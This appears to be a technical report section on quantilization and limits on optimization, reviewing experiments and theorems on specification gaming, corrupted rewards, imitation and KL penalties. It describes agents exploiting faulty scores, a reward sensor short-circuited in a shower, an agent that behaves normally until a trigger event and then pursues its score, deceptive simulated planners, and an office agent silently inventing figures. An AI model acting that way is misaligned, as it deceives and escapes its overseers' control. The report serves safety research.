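Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers hidden effects that can be benefits as well as harms. Carey splits a plan's true value into its score and an unmeasured remainder, which may be positive or negative but averages at least −k when people choose the plans. The score may therefore omit something important, as long as people usually respect it in what they do. Carey then looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed result, which depends on the limits on the remainder.

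| Unmeasured value of any plan | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than c | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's expected score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never less than −c | Maximizing or imitating | The larger of (highest score − c) and (base distribution's expected score − k) |
| No limit either way | Imitating | Base distribution's expected score − k |

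Taylor's original setting is the first row with c = 0, where unmeasured effects can only be harmful. In the second row, no plan can turn out worse than its score by more than c, so a maximizer risks losing only that amount and may as well take the top plan. If c is large, though, copying people is safer. A quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 has a weaker guarantee than the better of maximizing and copying people.

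The water company example shows why the guarantee fails in the third row. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the engineers' plans replaces old lead pipes, which saves little water but has a health benefit exactly as large as the harm from a disastrous pressure cut. The two cancel out, so the engineers' plans have an average unmeasured value of zero and look safe. A 0.01-quantilizer drops the lead-pipe plan because of its low score and returns the pressure cut 1 time in 100. Its expected loss is a hundredth of the harm, and in this row the harm has no limit. MIRI's announcement mentions the related weakness that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility.

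A general-purpose AI acting on its own is closest to the third row, since its actions could have enormous effects, good or bad. A narrow task may fit the first row if the effects that the score leaves out are mostly harmful.

Carey also points out that a strategy has no guaranteed limit on its losses if it gives any probability to a plan that people would never propose. Where plans vary continuously, any single plan has a base probability of zero, so a rule that always picks one plan has no guaranteed limit either. Choosing the plan with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behavior is one such rule.

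### Tests in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a faulty score and a true one:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line as fast as it can. The faulty score rewards it for being far to the right at each moment.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and travel forward. The faulty score is its average forward lean, which goes along with good performance when people are at the controls.
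- In Video Pinball, the faulty score is the game's own. A player can run it up by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true score deducts a penalty for doing so.

For each game, Carey trained one agent to maximize the faulty score and another to imitate recordings of human players. The quantilizers imitated only the recordings with the highest faulty scores, from the top half to the top hundredth depending on the quantilizer. Carey had 901 recordings of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball.

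The maximizers exploited the score in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned better true scores than the maximizers every time.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer that learned from the best 1% was substantially better than the imitator, but those that learned from larger shares were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it outperformed only the maximizing baseline in all three games.

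The pattern doesn't match the theory either. Quantilizers have a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the games in which the unmeasured part can never be positive, but they did best in Hopper. One likely reason is a shortage of data, since the best tenth of 380 pinball recordings is only 38. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network that learns from a few dozen games only approximates one. With five training runs per agent, the experiments are early evidence that quantilizing beats maximizing a bad score, but they give little reason to think that it usually beats copying people.

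### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn from rewards, some of which are false. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. Without some assumption about which rewards are false, no agent can reliably do well. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but it can't tell whether the false rewards come from the shower or the cakes.

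Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that false rewards are rare and high rewards common. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state of its world. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. This version doesn't use a human base distribution.

Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let f be the fraction of states with false rewards, and suppose that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have rewards of δ or more. The chance of picking a false one is then at most f/(1 − δ), and any other pick yields at least δ. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

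δ(1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1 percent of states have false rewards, the agent falls short of the best possible average by at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose almost all of the true reward.

The result also requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. Few real tasks meet these conditions. Everitt and colleagues give a more general version that chooses among whole courses of action, but its guarantee may be much weaker, and they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

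That version has to deal with a problem that also affects plans. If many routes lead to the shower, a random choice among high-scoring routes will usually end there. Likewise, a list of plans might contain a thousand versions of the pressure cut that differ only in their valve settings, and giving each plan an equal chance would then favor the pressure cut. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution is accurate, because the thousand versions then share the probability that the pressure cut would have had as a single plan.

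Everitt and colleagues tested their simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. With four goals, a standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the tile with the false reward and averaged a true reward of 0.009. The quantilizing agent, with δ at the recommended 0.8, averaged 0.765.

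With a single goal, the same setting averaged 0.049, less than the agent could have got by standing on an empty tile. Ending up on the goal and the false tile equally often would have averaged about 0.45, so the agent must have ended up on the false tile far more than half the time. Results also varied widely between runs, and an agent that picks one place and stays there does not correct a bad pick.

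### Delegating to a maximizer

A satisficer may hand its task to a maximizer, because a maximizer will probably meet the threshold. A quantilizer ranks building a maximizer alongside other plans, and even if that plan scores highest, it can become at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. According to MIRI's announcement, maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice but isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If the water company's engineers would propose an unrestricted optimizer once in a million plans, a 0.01-quantilizer would propose it at most once in 10,000.

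The protection depends on how safe the engineers' own plans are. If 5 percent of their plans include an automatic controller that minimizes leakage, a 0.1-quantilizer might propose such a plan half the time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, and suggests penalizing plans that would give the AI much more power than a quantilizer should have. One reader replied that quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, citing then-unpublished work by Alex Appel.

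### Targeted impact

The inequality that limits harm also limits success. If the engineers' plans have a 1 in a million chance of some great benefit, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of it. Taylor's variant, targeted-impact quantilization, is meant to gain more of the benefit of maximizing without a matching rise in harm. As MIRI describes it, designers require the AI to have little impact in a specified domain, but not overall. The water company might require that a plan barely affect water quality, but let the AI change leakage drastically.

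MIRI presents this only as something that quantilizing may allow, and there is reason to doubt it. An ordinary quantilizer limits even harms that nobody has thought of. If designers relax that limit everywhere except in a domain they have named, they have to think of the right domain and define "little impact" within it, which carries the same risk of loopholes as any impact penalty.

### Choosing q

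Designers can calculate q from the bound if they know the average hidden cost of human plans and how much cost is acceptable. Gillen objects that they usually know neither. Gillen proposes instead to measure how reliable the score is on ordinary plans, and to search only as hard as that reliability justifies.

In the simplest case, tests show that the score differs from true value by at most k on average when people choose the plans. Selecting the top fraction q can raise the average error to at most k/q, so the expected true value is at least the expected score minus k/q. The best q maximizes this difference. For the water company, k is $20,000, the expected cost of disaster under the base distribution. The last column of its table gives the difference, which is largest at q ≈ 0.046, between the rows. A more trustworthy score permits a harder search. If tests showed that k was half as large,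 the best q would also be half as large.

Gillen's full proposal replaces the single score with a range of beliefs about what people value. An AI learns these beliefs from examples of tasks done well and badly, with people's ratings of the results. Examples kept out of the training then provide an upper limit, B, on the average error of the beliefs for ordinary plans. Gillen measures error by the negative logarithm of the probability density that the beliefs assign to a plan's true value. This can be negative, so a constant C has to be added to make the proof work:

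average error after selection + C ≤ (B + C)/q.

The AI considers every set of values that satisfies this limit and chooses its plans to get the best possible result under the worst of those sets. The solution is always a quantilizer with the simpler measure of error, but with this one the AI sometimes also discards the very top of the ranking, because the estimates there are too noisy.

A useful limit is difficult to get. Gillen cites a theoretical guarantee that a classifier of handwritten digits has an error rate of at most about 16 percent, when its actual rate was about 1.8 percent. At q = 0.1 that guarantee would be worthless, because it would allow an error rate above 100 percent. Direct testing gives tighter limits but is poor at finding rare disasters. If 1,000 randomly drawn plans include no disasters, the true rate could easily be as high as 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1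 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 plans, and somebody would have to recognize a disastrous one on sight.

*AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), a follow-up by volunteers at the research program AI Safety Camp, questions whether an AI should need q at all. It argues that an agent with correct beliefs about the errors in its score should maximize expected true value and has no need to choose at random. If very high scores are mostly noise, for example, such an agent expects more true value from a plan with a modest score and picks that plan.

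Real agents won't have correct beliefs about their own errors. Those beliefs are then a second imperfect score, and maximizing by them recreates the original problem. On this argument, a quantilizer protects against the AI's mistaken beliefs about its own errors. Not knowing those errors also makes it hard to choose q.

### Filtering a language model's own words

*Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models make something similar easy to build, because a model can serve as a base distribution that anyone can sample from. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to a model's samples during generation.

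A language model produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal state the chance that the finished answer will be safe. At each step, their method draws several candidate tokens from the model and accepts the first whose estimated chance is at least a threshold c. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate. Tokens that pass keep the same relative probabilities as in the original model, as plans do in a quantilizer.

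Both this method and a quantilizer use closeness to protect what the score leaves out, but their scores measure different things. In the water company's case, the score measures usefulness, and closeness to human plans guards against harm. Here the score measures safety, and closeness to the original model preserves helpfulness and style.

The filter also uses a fixed threshold for the chance of safety, whereas a quantilizer keeps a fixed share of the probability. The filter changes nothing when every likely token passes, but it can move answers far from the model's original distribution when many fail, because small changes multiply over an answer. If the filter removes a tenth of the probability at each of ten steps, an answer that survives becomes about 2.9 times as likely as before.

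If the classifier were perfect, the filter would never make answers less safe on average, and the chance of a safe ending would stay at c or above throughout. Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on needless interference. Suppose the model answers every prompt safely with probability p. The filter then alters at most a fraction

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

of the answers that would have been safe anyway. With p = 0.9, that is about 11 percent for c = 0.5 and under 3 percent for c = 0.2. Because real classifiers make mistakes, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by checking it against a separate collection of safe answers.

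Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three small open-weight models. On three sets of prompts, it raised the share of harmless answers from 84 to 93.5 percent, from 76 to 93.5 percent and from 86 to 92.5 percent. A rival method, which adjusts every token's probability according to its safety estimate, reached 90.5, 79.5 and 88.5 percent. They then added random noise to the classifier's estimates. Across 15 comparisons with and without noise, their filter did better than the rival in 14. An error in a token's estimate affects the filter only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, whereas any error changes the rival's probabilities.

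Random noise is a mild test, because Taylor and Carey worry about errors that a search selects for. The experiment could also miss such errors, since the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled the classifier's training answers and judged the final results. If it mislabeled some harmful answers as safe, the classifier would have learned to let them through, and the judge would have counted them as successes.

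## Where the human-like distribution comes from

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of its base distribution, and an early objection to quantilizers shows what can go wrong with a bad one. Suppose plans are strings of bits, like computer programs, and the base distribution chooses each bit by tossing a coin. A q-quantilizer then performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose plan has to fit into log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 20 bits if q is one in a million.

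The argument has two parts. First, a random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of beginning with any given 20-bit program. The best 20-bit program, followed by bits that have no effect, therefore makes up about a millionth of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q set to one millionth must do about as well as that program. Second, a short program can generate a fixed list of random plans and carry out the one at a given position. One of the first few million plans is almost certain to rank in the top millionth, and an optimizer needs only a little over 20 bits to specify its position. The objector concluded that quantilizing only restricts an AI's output, an approach researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

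One reader replied that a quantilizer can use any base distribution, and that random strings are a poor choice. A humanoid robot given random motor commands will almost always twitch on the floor, so getting coffee from it would take an extremely small q, at which the 1/q bound gives no protection. But suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their commands would do better than they do. It is still equivalent to an optimizer with two bits of output, but those bits only select among things a person might have done with the joystick, and no command becomes more than four times as likely as before. The equivalence also holds for the robot given random commands, so the joystick robot is safer only because of its base distribution.

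### Recordings and imitators

MIRI warned that a quantilizer's results depend strongly on how designers specify the base distribution. The simplest source for this distribution is a record of what people have done. For the quantilizer experiments in three games, Carey played Mountain Car by hand and shared the work of recording Hopper with a student volunteer. In Hopper, "human-like" therefore meant resembling about four hours of play by two people.

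Recordings contain only real human behavior, but they soon run out. If the water company has 500 old plans on file, the top 1 percent is five plans, all of which its managers have already seen. The file also contains little information about plans that an engineer would propose once in 10,000 times, and it may have nothing for a situation the company hasn't faced before.

In behavioral cloning, engineers train a network to predict what a person would do in each recorded situation, then let it act in new ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, points out that demonstrations can teach skills that are hard to write down, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup. But the training covers only situations that the demonstrators encountered. If the robot grips the cup slightly wrong, it may face a situation that isn't in any of the recordings, and its next action is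 more likely to be wrong too.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews results on how fast an imitator's errors build up. If a network has an error rate of ε in the demonstrator's situations, its error over a task of T steps can grow to T²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 100 steps, that is 1, compared with 0.01 if no mistake led to another. Better training can reduce the figure to Tε where mistakes are easy to recover from. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a joint, errors can grow exponentially for a broad class of smooth policies, however the learner uses the demonstrations.

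A plan generator is less exposed to this problem than a robot, because a person reads the plan before anyone acts on it. Still, the model writes a long plan in a sequence of steps, and a strange paragraph near the start makes strange ones more likely later.

### Asking a language model for a good person

A language model that has learned to predict human writing contains information about how people plan in almost every field. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) suggests using this by prompting the model with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task and is about to describe how. Each answer is then a sample from the base distribution.

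The prompt may still produce someone who wrongly believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person yields better plans but also greater risks. For example, a brilliant biologist might invent something very useful that happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Jermyn regards this as a hazard of giving people more abilities, not one specific to AI.

Selecting among many answers adds further hazards. As q shrinks, the top answers stop resembling the work of biologists who are likely to be alive today. The model might instead be imitating an imaginary biologist more capable than any real one, a real biologist having the best insight of a lifetime, or a deceptive AI posing as a good and capable biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

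The 1/q bound still holds, but it compares the quantilizer with the model instead of with people. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the model's answers to the water company imitates a deceptive machine. A 0.01-quantilizer then returns such an answer at most 1 time in 1,000. The actual rate is probably close to that limit, because a deceiver would write a plan that scores well, whereas many of an incompetent engineer's bad plans score badly. It would also be hard to measure how often the model writes deceptive plans, since they are meant to look like good ones.

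A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a language model, when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little selection. The commenter said they were never meant to make language models themselves safer, and that unsafe training data is a bigger problem than the risk that selection adds. The last point seems right for moderate values of q, because a 0.01-quantilizer multiplies the risk by at most 100, and designers' estimates of how often the model writes dangerous plans could easily be off by a larger factor.

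Another commenter proposed training a model on its own output, so that the pretty good biologist it simulates improves little by little and nobody has to ask for a superhuman one. Jermyn was not very reassured, because there may be an equally gradual path from an average person to a very dangerous AI.

### What an uncertain imitator permits

An imitator trained only on data from people who behaved safely could still permit behavior that none of them would ever show. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an agent that pursues a score while a limit on KL divergence keeps it close to a learned imitator of trusted people.

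Training an imitator teaches it to give a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but doesn't ensure that it gives zero probability to everything they never do. Suppose the engineers would never open a certain valve, but the imitator gives opening it a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agent opens it that often. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, and the engineers' KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001. Yet the agent's KL divergence from the engineers is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

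A careful imitator will make many errors of this kind in new situations, because it has no data to rule the behavior out. To show how much behavior the data can leave possible, Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of how people behave. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more.

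Any program that fits the data so far can be modified to pursue the score as hard as possible once a certain event happens for the first time. If the modification adds Δ bits, the new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so data from before then can't change their relative weights.

The agent can therefore behave normally until the event and then switch to pursuing the score. Because the imitator has kept some probability for exactly this switch, the KL divergence is at most about Δ bits, however long the agent continues. Δ is small if the score and the event are both simple to describe. The event could be the first request after the water company buys another utility, for example. (Δ also includes a constant for the search procedure and the length of a number that depends on how high a score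 the agent demands.)

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car makers, who keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

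How much this matters depends on how far the agent may depart from the imitator in total. If Δ is 30 bits, the imitator might give the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and a single choice by a 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to only about one in 10 million. But an agent that may depart by 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) at each of 10,000 tokens can depart by 100 nats in total, and 30 bits is only about 21 nats. Ten successive choices at q = 0.01 could similarly multiply a probability by up to 10²⁰.

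No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A second model rated how positive each student reply was, and that rating was the agent's reward. The agent also had a fixed limit on its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the 256-token conversation.

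With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of its allowance to move towards silence, with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts, it chose the unmodified model as the better teacher 89 percent of the time against the 20-nat agent and 85 percent against the 10-nat agent.

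Longer conversations with the same total allowance had empty replies at least as often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average.

An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the agent is further from real teachers than it is from the model. Their doubt is a guess about people, though, and Mixtral may have learned silent replies from text that isn't conversation, such as blank templates in which one speaker's name follows another's. The experiment also doesn't reproduce the theorem exactly, since silence was a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward.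 But it shows an agent using a modest allowance to make a lasting switch to behavior that the imitator gave some probability.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to build the base distribution from an imitator that underestimates probabilities, such as one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed. That imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how a person behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give a plan probabilities of 0, 2 and 3 percent, the imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person to choose.

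If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person, and the imitator assigns zero probability to anything the person would never do. Somebody has to be available to answer, though less and less often as the imitator learns.

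In a toy example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda imagine a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, who may quit if the recommendations don't match their tastes. An imitator of this agent began with about half a million hypotheses. It asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 time steps, though nobody needed a restaurant at most of those steps. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

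This imitator also uses far too many hypotheses to run on realistic tasks, and nobody has a practical version at the scale of a modern language model. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all make the same mistake.

### How human-like current models are

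These arguments concern models trained only to predict what people do or write. The models that companies offered in 2025 and 2026 also went through extensive post-training, which turns a text predictor, known as a base model, into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that language models gave to each of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained assistants predicted people less well than their base models in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. Across four generations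 of Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16, while the base models got better at predicting people.

These differences are small by the usual standards of psychology, and they concern choices in experiments rather than plans. An average also reveals little about the rare plans that matter most for safety. The results still suggest that designers who want a human-like distribution should start from a base model, although Qwen's developers no longer release base models in the larger sizes. Prompting may not make up the difference. When Binz and colleagues added a participant's age, nationality, education and other details to the prompt, the predictions for that person hardly changed. This doesn't quite test Jermyn's prompt, which asks for a kind of person rather than a particular one. Training on human choices was more promising. Centaur, which was trained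 on some of the experiments, predicted choices in new ones better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations.

The way AI agents work gives more direct evidence about plans. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 office tasks to 48 freelance workers and four AI agents, and divided everyone's activity into steps. People and agents shared 83 percent of their main steps, almost always in the same order, but the details were very different. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos. At the next level of detail, their steps matched 35 percent of the steps taken by people who also used programs, but only 7 percent of the steps taken by people who didn't.

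One agent could not read the amounts on some scanned bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. An outline of its work would have looked human. So could an outline of a plan to lower water pressure at night, which may be routine or disastrous depending on a single number. A measure of closeness that compares only outlines would miss the difference. These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are out of date, but the problem of choosing how much detail to compare remains.

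Reinforcement learning can change the language of a plan as well as its steps. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. They prove that the reasoning before the answer can drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward, because the reward depends only on the answer. Training a model to copy a fixed set of examples, by contrast, limits the drift. One of their illustrations is a passage of internal reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the line "Ear illusions." In their experiments, models trained with the reward drifted more than models trained to copy when the task was too new for the base model's existing abilities. Separate training runs on the same data also developed different ways of writing.

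Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift averages over what people would write, so it becomes infinite if a model never produces something that people sometimes do. A quantilizer that drops a single bad plan would have infinite drift. A limit on dangerous novelty has to average over what the model produces instead. The theorem doesn't cover that kind of limit, so it doesn't prove that a very capable planner can't be human-like. Sullivan and Koller add that they don't know how much drift a practical level of reward requires.

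Designers could use a heavily trained model as the base distribution because it writes better plans. The 1/q bound would then limit harm relative to the plans that model normally produces, with no guarantee relative to human plans. The model's plans would reflect whatever it learned through reinforcement learning.

### Training a quantilizer

A designer with a trustworthy base distribution would still have to build the quantilizer. On Forethought's newsletter in 2026, one of the two people who wrote the proposal for risk-averse AIs said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

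*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for quantilizing in worlds with a finite number of states and actions, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. By this standard, quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The difficulty is that a list of every plan the water company could follow, with the probability that an engineer would choose each, is far too long to write down.

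A network could instead learn to quantilize approximately. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* suggests training it to maximize

expected score − γ × log(largest density ratio),

where γ sets how strongly to penalize departures from the base distribution. The exact solution is a quantilizer. In practice, the training program can estimate the largest ratio only from a sample of the network's plans. If the network produces a plan once in a million times and people would produce it once in a billion, its density ratio is 1,000, but a sample of a few thousand plans will almost certainly not include it. The penalty is therefore least reliable for rare plans.

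The same post describes a deeper problem. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't do it the way the person does. A network that the AI trains to imitate the person will usually fill in the grid wrongly. A quantilizer based on this network will rarely solve the puzzle unless γ is so low that the quantilizer hardly stays close to the network. Replacing the largest ratio with a gentler measure, such as KL divergence, makes success easier, but the AI may then solve the puzzle in a way no person would. A planner whose best abilities come from reinforcement learning could face the same choice between rarely succeeding and planning in ways no person would.

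Another suggestion is to train a second network to predict whether each plan came from the AI or from the base distribution, and to reward the AI for plans that the second network can't distinguish from those in the base distribution. This protects only against differences that the second network can learn to detect.

The remaining option is best-of-n sampling from a language model, with n at about 1/q. This only approximates a quantilizer, and the computation needed rises quickly. Ten bits of selection take about a thousand samples, and 20 bits take about a million, each of which must be scored. Jermyn expects that developers would get more from using the same computing power on a larger model. One commenter suggested training a second model on the selected plans to avoid repeating the sampling for every request. That model would also be an imitator, so it would have the same kind of uncertainty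 about new situations.

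## Capping samples and penalizing distance from a base model

Developers of language models already use best-of-n sampling and KL-penalized training, two limits that resemble quantilizing. Both keep a system close to a base model rather than to people.

### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n independent draws from a base model, so it can return a particular answer only if that answer is among the draws. If the base model produces the answer with probability p, the chance of this is

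1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

No answer therefore becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The proof doesn't use the score, so the cap holds for any way of choosing among the draws. It would hold even if the AI showed all n plans to a manager who always chose the most misleading one. If the manager rejected them all and asked for n more, the cap would rise to 2n.

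To find the KL divergence, rank the answers by score and give each one a percentile u between 0 and 1. The base model is equally likely to produce an answer at any percentile. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's probability density at u is nuⁿ⁻¹. This is also the density ratio, and averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if each answer is very unlikely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is otherwise an upper bound.

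At n = 100 the formula gives about 3.6 nats, compared with about 4.6 (ln 100) for a 0.01-quantilizer. Both have a cap of 100, but the quantilizer makes every plan in the top 1 percent 100 times as likely, while best-of-100 comes close to that factor only at the very top. At the 99th percentile, best-of-100 makes a plan 37 times as likely, and more than a third of the time it returns a plan from below the top 1 percent. In the water company's case, it returns a disastrous plan about 1 time in 100 if the disastrous plans outscore all the others, and about 1 time in 160 if they are spread evenly through the top 1 percent.

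### Penalizing distance during training

Best-of-n sampling needs n answers for every request. Training a model to score well moves that cost to the training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model on the reward model's score, with a penalty for distance from the base model. If P is the base distribution, Q the new one and s(x) the score of answer x, the training aims to maximize

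expected score under Q − (1/λ) × KL divergence of Q from P,

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The exact solution is

Q(x) = P(x) × e^(λs(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call this an exponential tilt of P. Each extra point of score makes an answer e^λ times as likely relative to the others, and answers with equal scores keep their original proportions. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text, so training only approximates the solution.

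For plans A, B and C from the first table in this report, the expected true value rises from 0.74 with no tilt to 0.86 at λ = 20. It then falls to 0.78 at λ = 100 and to 0.40 at λ = 500, where the generator returns plan C almost every time.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a tilt cannot make any answer more than e^λ times as likely as it was under the base model. If scores have no upper limit, there is no limit on how many times more likely a tilt can make an answer.

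### What an average limit permits

Developers often adjust the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value. This limits the average log density ratio, which can stay low while a few density ratios become very large. Suppose training raises a plan's probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The density ratio is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2, but the average weights this by the plan's new probability, so it adds only 0.092 nats. All the other plans become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.01 and leaves a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, yet it could never make the same plan more likely than 1 in 10,000.

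*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a third measure that lies between these two, the chi-squared divergence. It equals the average density ratio under the new distribution, minus 1. It has no logarithm, so large ratios count for much more. In the example, the average density ratio is about 101, slightly higher than a 0.01-quantilizer's 100.

For a 0.01-quantilizer, the largest and average density ratios are both 100, and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. For each value, the table gives the highest probability that a bad plan could have if that value were the limit.

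| Limit | Plan with a base probability of 1 in a million | The water company's disasters (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No density ratio above 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Average density ratio of at most 100 | 1% | 10% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% | 57% |

These are worst cases. A tilt raises a plan's probability only according to its score, so disasters could reach 57 percent only if they outscored ordinary plans by a wide margin. But anyone who relies on a KL limit is assuming that margin is small.

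If the score's errors all lie within a range of width M, limiting the KL divergence to d nats guarantees that the average error changes by at most M√(d/2), as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. This maximum change is a fifth of the range at 0.08 nats and the whole range at 2 nats, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for best-of-100, although the cap on density ratios still applies.

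### Scores with enormous errors

Average limits are weakest when the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a score t falls more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a distribution can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

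Suppose that the base model's answers exceed a score of t with probability 1/t³. There are many ways to raise the average score by at least 100:

| Answers to make more common | New frequency | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 |
| Scores above 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 |
| Scores above 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.00004 |

The more extreme the answers, the less often the model has to produce them and the smaller its penalty for distance from the base model. If the extreme scores come from errors and true value is not itself heavy-tailed, the average true value stays about where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A cap of 100 on density ratios rules out all three rows, since at most 1 in 10 billion answers could then score above 10,000.

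The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If error and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

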